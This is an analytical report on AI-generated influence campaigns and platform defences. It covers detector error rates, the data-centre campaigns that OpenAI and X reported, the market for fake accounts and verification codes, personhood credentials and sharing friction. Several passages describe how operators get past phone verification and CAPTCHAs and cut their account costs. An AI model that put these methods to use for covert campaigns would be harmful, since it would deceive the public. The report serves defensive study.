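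Those false alarms also fell unevenly. The detector wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source war reports and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war, however, a detector based on wording wrongly flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same agencies resemble one another, whatever their politics. The groups are small, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but a platform that used such a tool without checking would punish some political communities more than others.

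Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns inside a simulated Telegram in which AI played the genuine channels too. Every detector failed because the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Some of these channels retold the campaign's story, and the detector then flagged several of them as members. The simulation is crude, but this mistake could easily happen in reality, since people persuaded by a campaign will sound like it.

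Coordination doesn't prove manipulation. Fans, unions and protest movements all coordinate, and the literature reviewed in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) separates deliberate coordination from collective behaviour that emerges without it. Manipulation can also go unnoticed. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that every AI-run account can behave within the normal range while the accounts together push one view.

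### What only the companies can see

Platforms hold evidence that outsiders cannot collect, such as IP addresses, login patterns, device details and connections between accounts. Rewording a post does not change this evidence, so it has probably lost less value than other evidence as AI has improved. But operators can hide their location, and as DiResta explains, signals that tie a network to China do not always establish who runs it or whether the government directs it.

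An AI company can see what the operators asked for. A request for fifty angry comments from fifty invented Americans reveals intent in a way that the finished comments do not, and the company sees it before anyone publishes the comments. The company loses this view when operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, which Olejnik did on consumer hardware.

### Why most flags can be wrong

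Because fake accounts are rare compared with genuine ones, even a good detector is unreliable on its own. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 100,000 of them (0.1%) fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 999,000 genuine ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Suspending every flagged account would remove about eleven genuine accounts for each fake one.

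At a lower false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which Gemini 4 Carbon achieved on long texts, the detector would flag only 9,990 genuine accounts, and 90% of its flags would be correct. But that rate is for detecting AI-written text, not fake accounts. If all the fake accounts posted AI-written text and one genuine user in ten sometimes did too, a perfect text classifier would flag 100,000 fake accounts and 9.99 million genuine ones, so 99% of its flags would be on genuine accounts.

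Platforms make their flags more reliable by requiring a second sign that an account is fake. Suppose a check of login records is as accurate as the first detector and makes its mistakes independently. Of the accounts already flagged, it also flags 81,000 fake ones and 9,990 genuine ones, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. But the platform now misses 19,000 fake accounts instead of 10,000. The gain is also smaller if the two checks tend to flag the same genuine accounts. If the second check flags half of the genuine accounts that the first one flagged, only 14% of the remaining flags are right.

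Reviewing networks instead of single accounts helps for a similar reason. Suppose investigators find ten accounts that seem to be linked, and act only if the detector flags at least five. With independent errors and a 1% false-alarm rate, about one in 40 million groups of ten genuine accounts would meet that test, while ten fake accounts would almost always meet it. This result also depends on the errors being independent. At the 29% false-alarm rate that the Telegram study found for war-report channels, ten genuine channels would meet the test 13% of the time, so a person who knows the community should look at the group before the platform removes it.

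### The data-centre campaign

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned.

The operators of the first campaign, named "Data Center Bandwagon", were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. Fake accounts on X then posted the material next to links to real news stories.

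The prompts revealed much more than the posts could. The operators used ChatGPT to polish internal work reports on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep them from being removed. The operators also targeted Chinese critics abroad, including the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", though OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on Li.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and gave instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI could not determine which institution the operators belonged to.

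OpenAI tied this group to another set of X accounts that falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Those accounts did not seem to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI linked them by their behaviour rather than by prompts. They reposted material from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended them on its own. OpenAI rated this activity Category One, the lowest category on the Breakout Scale. It found no meaningful spread of the data-centre posts beyond the operation.

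In late August, X announced that its safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and warned that 200 of them could "manipulate a legitimate debate" on AI and energy in the United States. At least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). X gave no figures for the accounts' reach and no details of their ties to China, and TechSpot noted that X did not say what the rest of the accounts had been posting.

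TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill, who co-directs a disinformation research centre at Clemson University, searched for the posts behind X's claim. He looked up capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended X accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

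This is strong evidence about the posts Linvill found but weaker evidence about the rest, because searching one hashtag won't find everything that 200 accounts wrote. There was also activity on other platforms. Radio Big Boy (2026) carried a news report that Graphika had linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, and that these accounts were also posting about AI and data centres. Still, Linvill and OpenAI worked from different evidence and both found almost no audience.

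Detection worked well in this case. X removed the accounts after two or three posts, months before anyone wrote about them. In the cost model, *m* was two or three, and the posts earned nothing to offset the cost.

### What the publicity did

X, which had shut down the campaign, included screenshots of the campaign's posts in its announcement. The announcement had 3.2 million views when TNW reported on it, or about 35,000 for every campaign post that Linvill found, so it probably gave the campaign its largest audience by far.

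Some coverage then made the operation sound much bigger than it was. Axios headlined its article *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although the article itself said that opposition was "very real" and that the campaigns OpenAI found had failed to catch on. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire article *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that the bots had pushed "viral claims". An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), recorded the case as manipulation that harmed communities, although Linvill had found no readers for the operation. The OECD warns that such entries are not its official view.

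The impression of manipulation was useful to people who wanted the data centres built, and they were alleging it before either company published anything. In early June, pro-AI groups were blaming bots and China for the opposition, while critics answered that the industry was using China as a bogeyman, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Kevin O'Leary, who is developing a large data centre in Utah, had said in a May video that foreign influence was behind opposition to the project. On the day OpenAI published its report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese manipulation of public opinion on data centres, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. OpenAI's finding that the campaign had not spread does not seem to have slowed these accusations.

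The opposition was genuine. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. Graphika had tracked the debate for a year and concluded that Americans were leading it. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had just frozen data-centre construction there and said on Fox News that this had nothing to do with China. The posts deceived readers about who was speaking, but their claims were not invented. X did not call any of them false, and TechSpot cited a Bloomberg analysis showing that electricity prices had risen by up to 267% in areas near data centres.

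It also matters who publishes the findings. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report on Chinese data-centre propaganda he had seen came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in the construction. OpenAI needs data centres, as do the companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and Linvill's search confirmed that the accounts existed, but it is a reason to want people outside these companies to have the data. DiResta compares the episode with the way some on the American left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016, and argues that the public should know what happened before foreign involvement becomes an excuse to dismiss real opposition.

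Nobody has measured whether the announcement changed anyone's view of the opponents, so the size of this harm is unknown. A company could reduce the risk fairly easily by publishing the number of real viewers next to the number of accounts. An announcement that two hundred accounts had reached almost no readers would have been hard to turn into a headline about China.

### Why platforms still need detection

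Platforms still have reason to look for influence campaigns. Faster removal raises the cost of every post, as in the cost model, and stops some operations before they find an audience. A simulation by He and colleagues suggests that timing matters. They placed 80 AI agents with a fixed view on abortion among 200 AI agents that imitated Reddit users. When they withdrew the 80 agents after ten rounds, the share of imitated users who held that view ended up 1 percentage point higher than without the campaign. Withdrawing them after thirty rounds left it 5.5 points higher. Real people may respond differently from chatbots trained on Reddit, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but it seems plausible that earlier removal leaves a campaign with less influence.

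Early removal also helps other platforms if someone shares the findings. The Stanford Internet Observatory checked accounts that Meta had identified as fake and found dozens still active on X, including 81 linked to China.

Detection is also the only way to learn who is responsible. A rule that limits sharing for everyone hinders influence operators and ordinary users alike, without revealing who the operators are. The EU could sanction Russia's Social Design Agency only because investigators had traced a campaign to it. OpenAI's account of a private firm with provincial government clients came from reading what the operators had typed, and analysis of the posts on X could not have produced it.

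### Who can check a takedown

The value of a published takedown depends on whether someone independent can examine the evidence. Twitter released data on the six midterm networks the day before Musk bought the company. Researchers could then question Twitter's attribution and follow the personas onto other sites, where Twitter couldn't see them. DiResta writes that this work sometimes supported Twitter's findings and sometimes didn't.

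Most of that access is gone. Congressional investigators and others portrayed the contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as censorship, and by early 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that X had mostly stopped taking part when companies shared information about influence networks. DiResta finds it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement about what looks like the same network. In earlier years the companies would have talked to each other, and researchers would have had the data.

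Outsiders can still find campaigns on their own when the accounts are visible. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about American elections. Outsiders can't easily check a campaign that a platform has already deleted. Linvill did so for some accounts in August because Clemson had kept its own archive and one unusual hashtag was legible in X's screenshots, but there was no hashtag to search for with the other 199,800 accounts.

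## Fake accounts, bought engagement and advertising money

X suspended the data-centre accounts after two or three posts each. How much such fast suspensions hurt the operators depends on the price of a replacement account, which researchers now track daily.

### From SIM card to campaign

Most platforms text a verification code to anyone opening an account. Businesses called SIM farms hold thousands of SIM cards, or blocks of virtual numbers, and sell the codes sent to them. Account sellers use these codes to register accounts in bulk, then sell the accounts. Engagement sellers use large numbers of accounts to provide likes, comments, views and followers, which they sell in fixed packages. Influence-for-hire firms sell whole campaigns or the tools to run them, as the companies behind GTG-54002 and GTG-84005 did.

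An operator can buy at any of these stages. A state agency can instead use its own SIM cards and buy nothing, which makes states hard to detect in this market. Anton Dek, who studies the market at the University of Cambridge, suspects that they still outsource some of the work to smaller sellers.

In October 2025 European police raided a SIM farm in an operation codenamed SIMCARTEL. They seized 40,000 active SIM cards and 1,200 devices for running them, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. The business had rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. Its customers had set up almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. Investigators linked it to about 3,200 fraud cases and did not mention politics. Influence operators probably buy from the same sellers as scammers, so a measure that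 raises prices for scammers would raise them for influence operators too.

Disposable phone numbers, some of which cost almost nothing, let people receive verification codes without using a phone of their own. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) reports that people mostly used them to get round account checks, and that messages connected with fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments all sent codes to these numbers.

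### What an account costs

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and chose a handful that publish both prices and stock in machine-readable form. A script collects the price and the number of verifications on offer for each country and platform pair. The researchers then average the sellers' prices, weighted by stock, so an unusual price on a few verifications has little effect on the result.

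These are asking prices for a code, and some codes don't work. Researchers trying to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. If a seller keeps the money for failed attempts, a one-in-five success rate means each working code costs about five times the listed price.

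The table applies the cost model to average prices for the year to July 2025, still assuming that an AI-written post costs one cent and a real viewer is worth one cent.

| Verification | Average price | Break-even reach if the account lasts 50 posts | Break-even reach if it lasts 2 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, all platforms | $0.10 | 1.2 | 6 |
| US, all platforms | $0.26 | 1.5 | 14 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | 3 | 52 |
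| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 | 7.5 | 163 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 | 11 | 248 |

The invented prices in the earlier example, thirty cents and five dollars, are close to the real prices in the United States and Japan. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID.

Japan's high price protects Japanese users much less than the table suggests. As Roozenbeek points out, an account registered in Russia can post on Facebook about American elections, and most readers will never know where it was registered. An operator on Facebook or X can therefore use numbers from the cheapest country that the platform accepts, and even a British number cost only $0.10 on average in the year to July 2025. Telegram and WhatsApp tie each account to a visible phone number, so an operator who wants to look local there has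 to buy local numbers. Labels showing an account's country could make it harder to look local on other platforms, though many sellers already offer ways round them.

Account prices near elections fit this explanation. The researchers looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations caused the extra demand, but they can't tell from prices who was buying, and scammers may also be busier during an election. Either way the increase is small, at about 15 cents per WhatsApp account, or $150 for a thousand.

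Ready-made accounts can cost even less than a code. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts work on an annual test of platforms for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Their *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) reports average prices of 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X, 7.2 for TikTok, 8.6 for Facebook and 71.5 for VKontakte, a Russian social network. A code for X costs about ten American cents, so sellers of X accounts appear to be losing money.

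One explanation is that a single phone number can verify several accounts. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects a defence that relies on making accounts expensive. If a number costs $1 and each account has another $0.10 of costs that can't be shared, an account costs $1.10 when it has its own number and $0.30 when five accounts share one. Using published prices for phone verification, they find that a platform which assumes one number per account overestimates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite an older study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used numbers that supported five or more accounts. Quality probably explains some of the gap too, since the cheapest accounts may be close to suspension when they are sold.

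### Making accounts dearer

A platform could respond by demanding a more expensive kind of phone number, but Maleki and colleagues show that this can hurt honest users most. If the number in the example costs $5 instead of $1, an honest newcomer with one account pays $5.10, while an attacker with five accounts per number pays $1.10 per account. A limit of one account per number works better because it raises the attacker's cost from $0.30 to $1.10 per account and leaves the cost unchanged for a person with one account. However, it hurts families who share a phone and anyone who keeps a second account for privacy.

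Platforms differ in how well they stop automatic registration. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote a program that tried to open accounts. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube let the program register without solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines. X and Instagram required a CAPTCHA, but the researchers could pay a service to solve it. Yet Facebook accounts were on sale for less than nine cents, so even a platform that blocks scripted registration well has raised the price by only a few cents.

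Platforms can also limit how often new accounts post. If a platform takes ten days to recognise a fake account and limits new accounts to one post a day, the account publishes 10 posts instead of perhaps 500. At ten cents an account, this adds one cent to the cost of each post and raises break-even reach from 1 to 2. At the Japanese price, the same limit raises it from 2 to about 50. A posting limit is therefore a serious obstacle only when accounts are expensive.

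A waiting period gives the platform time to find an account before it can do anything. Five weeks after the NATO team bought engagement, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts that delivered it, up from 13% in 2024. X had removed 82% and TikTok 4%. If new accounts had to wait five weeks, and platforms caught them at the same rate, an operator would need to buy between five and six accounts on X for each one that survived. On TikTok nearly every account would survive. These figures probably overstate the benefit of a waiting period, because a dormant account gives platforms much less evidence than one that sells engagement.

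Operators can avoid a waiting period by stockpiling accounts or buying old ones, as the proxy behind the 940 Hong Kong accounts seems to have done. The rule would mostly slow operators who need to react to sudden news. It would also silence ordinary people who join a platform because something has just happened in their town.

Governments can instead restrict the supply of phone numbers. In 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had withdrawn Russian numbers. Sellers in Russia still offer numbers from other countries, so a law in one country mostly moves the trade to another unless platforms also refuse the cheapest foreign numbers.

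### Paid badges

A subscription seems like a good way to separate people from bots, since a few dollars a month is affordable for one person but adds up for someone with a thousand accounts. Elon Musk gave this as one reason for introducing a paid option on Twitter. The company had previously given a blue badge to public figures and organisations after checking who they were, and in November 2022 it began selling the same badge for about $8 a month.

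Within days, impersonators had bought badges for accounts that posed as companies and celebrities. A fake account for the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise. Twitter suspended sales and resumed them the next month. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it considered it deceptive to sell the badge to anyone while doing little to check buyers' identities.

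The fee made a badged account cost much more than a ten-cent verification code. If an account costs $8 and lasts for 50 posts, its break-even reach is about 17. But X also gave subscribers' replies more prominence, so operators got extra reach as well as a badge that readers had learned to trust. They could pay for a few leading accounts and use free ones for the rest. A fee shows that someone has a means of payment, and one person can pay many times. The damage came from giving paying subscribers the badge that had marked a checked identity.

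Fees also weigh most on people with low incomes and don't deter abuse that earns more than the fee, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials*. Schroeder and colleagues still think a symbolic subscription fee could help against botnets. It probably could help against operators who need many cheap accounts, provided that the fee doesn't also buy reach or a badge that looks like proof of identity.

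### Proving that an account belongs to one person

Adler and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a way to limit accounts without charging for them. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder show a website that they are a real person, without revealing which person. It would work like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government office that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The application depends on something that happened offline, such as getting a passport, because an AI system can't turn up in person.
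2. The issuer checks whether it has already given this person a credential. If it hasn't, it issues one, and the person stores it on a phone.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone sends the website a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Here the statement is that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it on this website.
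4. The website records a pseudonym that belongs to this credential on this website only. If the holder tries to open another account, or comes back after a ban, the website can recognise the credential and refuse. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, and nobody can match them, even if the websites and the issuer share their records.
5. The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to confirm it again, so a stolen or sold credential doesn't work for ever.

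The second step stops a person from collecting many credentials from one issuer. They could still get one from each of several issuers, which Adler and colleagues accept because a single issuer would hold too much power over who can speak online. If a website accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can open at most 15 accounts. An operator would then need 67 people to open a thousand accounts, whereas today the verification codes would cost about $100.

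The credential limits how many accounts a person has, but a holder can still let an AI agent run them. Credentials also have little effect if accounts without them get the same treatment, so a platform has to give verified accounts an advantage, such as a label or more reach.

A campaign could rent real people's credentials, much as people already sell accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid freelancers $251.90 to open 2,290 YouTube accounts and hand them over, or eleven cents each. Real people had created those accounts, so methods that look for many accounts with one creator could not be expected to find them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a website lets people use a credential without limit. With a limit, a person who rents out a credential has only a few accounts to sell and risks being banned from the website.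 The rent is unknown, but at a hypothetical $20 per account, break-even reach would be 41 for an account that lasts 50 posts and about 1,000 for one that lasts two. Thieves could also hijack verified accounts, which is why both Adler's group and Schroeder's recommend regular reconfirmation.

Requiring credentials could also exclude people, since around 850 million have no official identification and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest that websites should require credentials only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone. That protects access, but if reach is one of the extra features, fewer people will hear those without documents. Issuers that accept other kinds of evidence, such as vouching by people who know the applicant, would reduce this problem but would probably also be easier to cheat.

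A government could refuse credentials to its opponents, and readers might then dismiss those opponents as bots for lacking one. The cryptography is supposed to prevent even the issuer from tracing what a holder does, which would make a credential much safer for an anonymous dissident than uploading a passport. But people who live under surveillance may not believe this.

A government that issues credentials could also create false ones for its own influence operators. Adler and colleagues list fraudulent issuing as a threat and suggest outside audits, which a hostile state is unlikely to allow. Platforms could refuse credentials from that state, but they would also shut out its genuine citizens, including dissidents. More cryptography won't solve this problem, which seems to be the hardest one for personhood credentials as a defence against state campaigns.

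Such systems have also seen little use at scale. Worldcoin, the largest related project, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, far fewer than the number of users on any major social network.

### Whether a state would notice

*SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) estimated what a foreign operator would pay to keep up 6,200 false identities under much stricter checks, which would confirm that each user is a real, unique person in the right country and require credit cards and matching documents. The operator would have to hire people in that country, at about $4,000 a month in pay and $1,500 in rent, and supply them with forged documents. The estimated total was $17.1 million to $17.6 million a month.

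Verification codes for 6,200 accounts on X would cost about $620 at present prices, or about $31,000 at the Japanese price. Subscriptions at $8 each would cost about $50,000 a month. All these sums are very small for a government. The strict scheme would cost over $200 million a year, more than a tenth of what Russia plans to spend on its state-controlled media in 2026. A state could still afford that for one important election, but probably not as a routine expense in dozens of countries.

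Researchers have observed price increases of only cents or a few dollars, which are too small to deter a state by themselves. The increases matter more when removal is fast, as the last column of the table shows, and most to small commercial operators, who have to earn the money back.

If accounts became expensive, operators could turn to advertising. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake accounts that were ready to run advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and configured another on X. They spent €130 on advertisements and got 206,234 views, or about 0.06 cents per view. Because the platforms distributed the advertisements, the researchers expected these views to come naturally. An operator who only needs people to see a message has no reason to pay more than this for views through fake accounts. If a view is worth its advertising price, the break-even reach of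 a ten-cent account that lasts 50 posts rises from 1.2 to about 16. Fake accounts are still useful for making a message look like the opinion of ordinary people, which advertisements can't do as well. Because operators could switch to advertising, stricter rules for ordinary accounts should also apply to advertisers.

### What fake popularity costs

The NATO team also tested the market for engagement between September and November 2025 by publishing 126 non-political posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms and ordering engagement from ten sellers. It received about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 fake accounts, at a reported cost of €252, or a quarter of a cent each. The same report gives almost the same total for its separate advertising test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, but the payments to the ten sellers also came to about $230.

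Each account delivered only about three items for the researchers, and sellers could use it for other customers at the same time. Sellers can spread the price of an account over a very large number of sales, which explains why engagement is cheap and why a modest rise in account prices would hardly change the price of engagement.

Platforms are slowly getting better at removing fake engagement. After four weeks, 43% of the bought engagement was still visible on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook and all on Bluesky. VKontakte deleted 96% of the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Posts usually reach their audience early, and sellers delivered about three-quarters of the orders within 72 hours, so most of the removals probably came too late to change what people saw. Platforms could do more by not counting doubtful engagement from the start.

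The sellers seem to be small businesses. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced cryptocurrency payments to four of them, but lost track of six of the ten payments when the money entered pooled accounts at payment companies. The largest of the four sellers, apparently based in Russia, received $265,261 through one address in about 26 months, and its income fell sharply after 2024, an election year. Sellers can use many addresses, so their real income may be much higher. Most of the posts that the fake accounts promoted were cryptocurrency scams and commercial offers, but the share of political and military content was growing.

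### When platforms pay the operators

Facebook and YouTube share advertising revenue with people who publish on them, and Facebook also pays bonuses for popular content. In the cost model, these payments make up most of a viewer's value to a commercial operator. If a platform paid $1 per thousand views, a viewer would be worth a tenth of a cent, and a ten-cent account that lasts 50 posts would need 12 viewers per post to break even. If the platform stopped paying, the operator could not break even with an audience of any size unless it had another source of income.

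Paying people for engagement also gives them a reason to buy it. The NATO team found that €10 could buy 156,000 fake views on X, about 6.4 cents per thousand. If a platform paid more than that for such views, anyone could profit by buying views of their own posts. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms leave synthetic engagement out of payouts and publish audited figures on bot traffic.

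Engagement bonuses can reward invented stories even when the readers are real. The journalist Craig Silverman reported in Indicator that he had found 95 Facebook pages, with more than 7.7 million followers in total, that regularly posted made-up headlines to attract engagement. Meta was revising its bonus programme at the time. It already had rules against these pages, but it removed 81 of them only after Silverman asked about them. It did so because fake accounts managed the pages or because they posed as American while posting about politics and social issues.

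Pages can also keep earning after repeated warnings. In Bosnia, the non-profit WHAT TO FIX and the fact-checking organisation Raskrinkavanje examined over 290 Facebook pages that a fact-checking partner of Meta had flagged more than ten times. Euronews (2026) reported that 51 of the pages, about 18%, had been in at least one of Facebook's payment programmes, and that some pages still made money after a suspension.

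Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a similar pattern in public data. On YouTube, 81% of the low-credibility channels that were eligible for payment seemed to receive it, compared with 90% of the high-credibility ones. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%. Low credibility is a judgement about content, and many of these channels may be open about who runs them, so the figures do not measure how much money goes to covert campaigns. They do suggest that YouTube's payment rules hardly distinguish between the two groups.

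According to CAAD (2026), a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, WHAT TO FIX proposes that Meta check a page's full history of fact-checking flags before admitting it to a payment programme, and publish how many violations lead to exclusion. Checking that history depends on having fact-checkers. Meta used to refuse payment for content they had rated false, but the rule stopped having effect in the United States when the company stopped working with American fact-checkers in January 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*.

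Platforms could decide who gets paid without judging whether posts are true. They need bank details to pay anyone, so they could check the identity and location of the people behind a page at that point, and count only engagement from accounts they have reason to trust. The location check would catch a page that poses as American but is run from elsewhere. Most anonymous users, including dissidents who take no money from the platform, would not have to identify themselves. Dissidents who live on their earnings would have to trust the platform with their names, and operators of deceptive pages could pay someone else to collect the money.

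Cutting off payments would probably hurt content farms most. The entrepreneurs in Veles posted about American politics because it was profitable, and they could have switched topics if it had stopped making money. But they earned much of their money from advertising on their own websites, so platforms alone could not have cut off all of it. Some operators could also move to scams or sell their pages.

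For a state, payments from platforms are at most a small subsidy. WHAT TO FIX found that pages belonging to the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik were in Facebook's payment programmes, and that most had joined before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its *What Meta Said, and What We're Saying Back* (2025) adds that pages linked to these broadcasters and to other entities under EU sanctions stayed on Meta's lists of paid publishers for months after the sanctions began. The organisation repeatedly notified Meta about 11 accounts that seemed to belong to sanctioned actors, and on 20 July 2026 it still saw public signs of payment on four of them. These signs do not prove that Meta paid the accounts, but its records would show whether it did. If it did, stopping the payments would enforce the sanctions, but RT would keep publishing because the Russian government funds it.

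## Friction before posting and sharing

A covert campaign with a government sponsor does not need income from platforms, but it still needs real people to share its posts, as ordinary users did with the Russian posts in 2016. A platform can make sharing slightly harder for everyone by adding an extra tap, a delay or a question after someone presses the share button.

Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, recommend this kind of friction as an alternative to designs that favour speed for the sake of engagement and advertising revenue. Friction can reduce sharing because some people decide it is no longer worth the trouble, while others use the pause to notice that they doubt the post or don't want their name attached to it. Reposting normally gives people little reason to stop and think, since it takes one click and puts less of their reputation at risk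 than writing a post (*How online misinformation works*, 2025).

### Why small cuts in sharing add up

Suppose that each person who sees a post causes *R* more people to see it, on average, by sharing it. If one viewer in 100 shares the post and each share reaches 90 new people, *R* is 0.9. One initial viewer then leads to *R* viewers in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total is

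1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

When each viewer's shares bring in an average of 0.9 new viewers (*R* = 0.9), each initial viewer leads to a total audience of 10. A prompt that makes people share 20% less often would lower *R* to 0.72 and the audience to about 3.6. The audience shrinks by nearly two-thirds because every lost share also removes the shares that would have followed it.

When *R* is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the post spreads until it runs out of new people to reach. The table gives the total audience per initial viewer.

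| Cut in sharing | *R* starts at 0.5 | *R* starts at 0.9 | *R* starts at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10 | Keeps growing |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 8.3 |

Hardly anyone shares the typical campaign post, so friction has almost no effect on it. Friction has the most effect on the rare post that is about to spread widely, and some sponsors are paying mainly for posts like that.

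Whether this makes a campaign unprofitable depends on its other costs. Suppose the operator's accounts bring each post two real viewers and *R* is 0.9. Each post then reaches 20 people, or about 7 if the prompt cuts sharing by 20%. In the break-even table, an AI-written post from a thirty-cent account that lasts 50 posts breaks even at 1.6 viewers, so the campaign still profits. If the platform removes accounts after two posts, each post needs 16 viewers to break even, and the prompt makes the campaign unprofitable.

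The model assumes that every new viewer comes from a share. If a recommendation algorithm supplies half of them regardless of shares, a 20% cut in sharing lowers *R* from 0.9 to only 0.81, and the audience to 5.3.

A platform-wide figure for lost shares is also easy to misread. If other posts fill people's feeds and they see as much as before, a 20% drop in total shares means people share 20% less of what they see. But the total may also have fallen because each lost share led to further lost shares. In the model, an initial viewer at *R* = 0.9 brings in nine others. If the 20% drop already includes the further lost shares, that viewer brings in 7.2 others instead of nine, and the audience per initial viewer falls only from 10 to 8.2.

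### Twitter's quote prompt

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to open a box for adding a comment. Users could still post an ordinary retweet by leaving the box empty, so the change added little more than an extra tap. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets (retweets with a comment) rose by 26%. The two combined fell by 20%, because retweets had made up about 94% of the total.

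These figures come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, in the weeks around an election. Twitter had also stopped recommending some tweets from accounts that people didn't follow, and was showing American users notices about voting by mail and delayed results. Those changes or the news may explain some of the 20%.

Twitter withdrew the prompt on 16 December because it didn't seem to make people share more thoughtfully, as the company had hoped. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word. *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that people took longer to quote a tweet while the prompt was in place, but didn't write longer or better-argued comments. Only people who had often quoted tweets before the change became more thoughtful, so the prompt was probably just a nuisance for most users.

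A nuisance is enough to slow a campaign, but it slows good posts as well as bad ones. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average just after the change. Retweets of outlets with a poor record for accuracy fell no more than those of the others, and possibly less.

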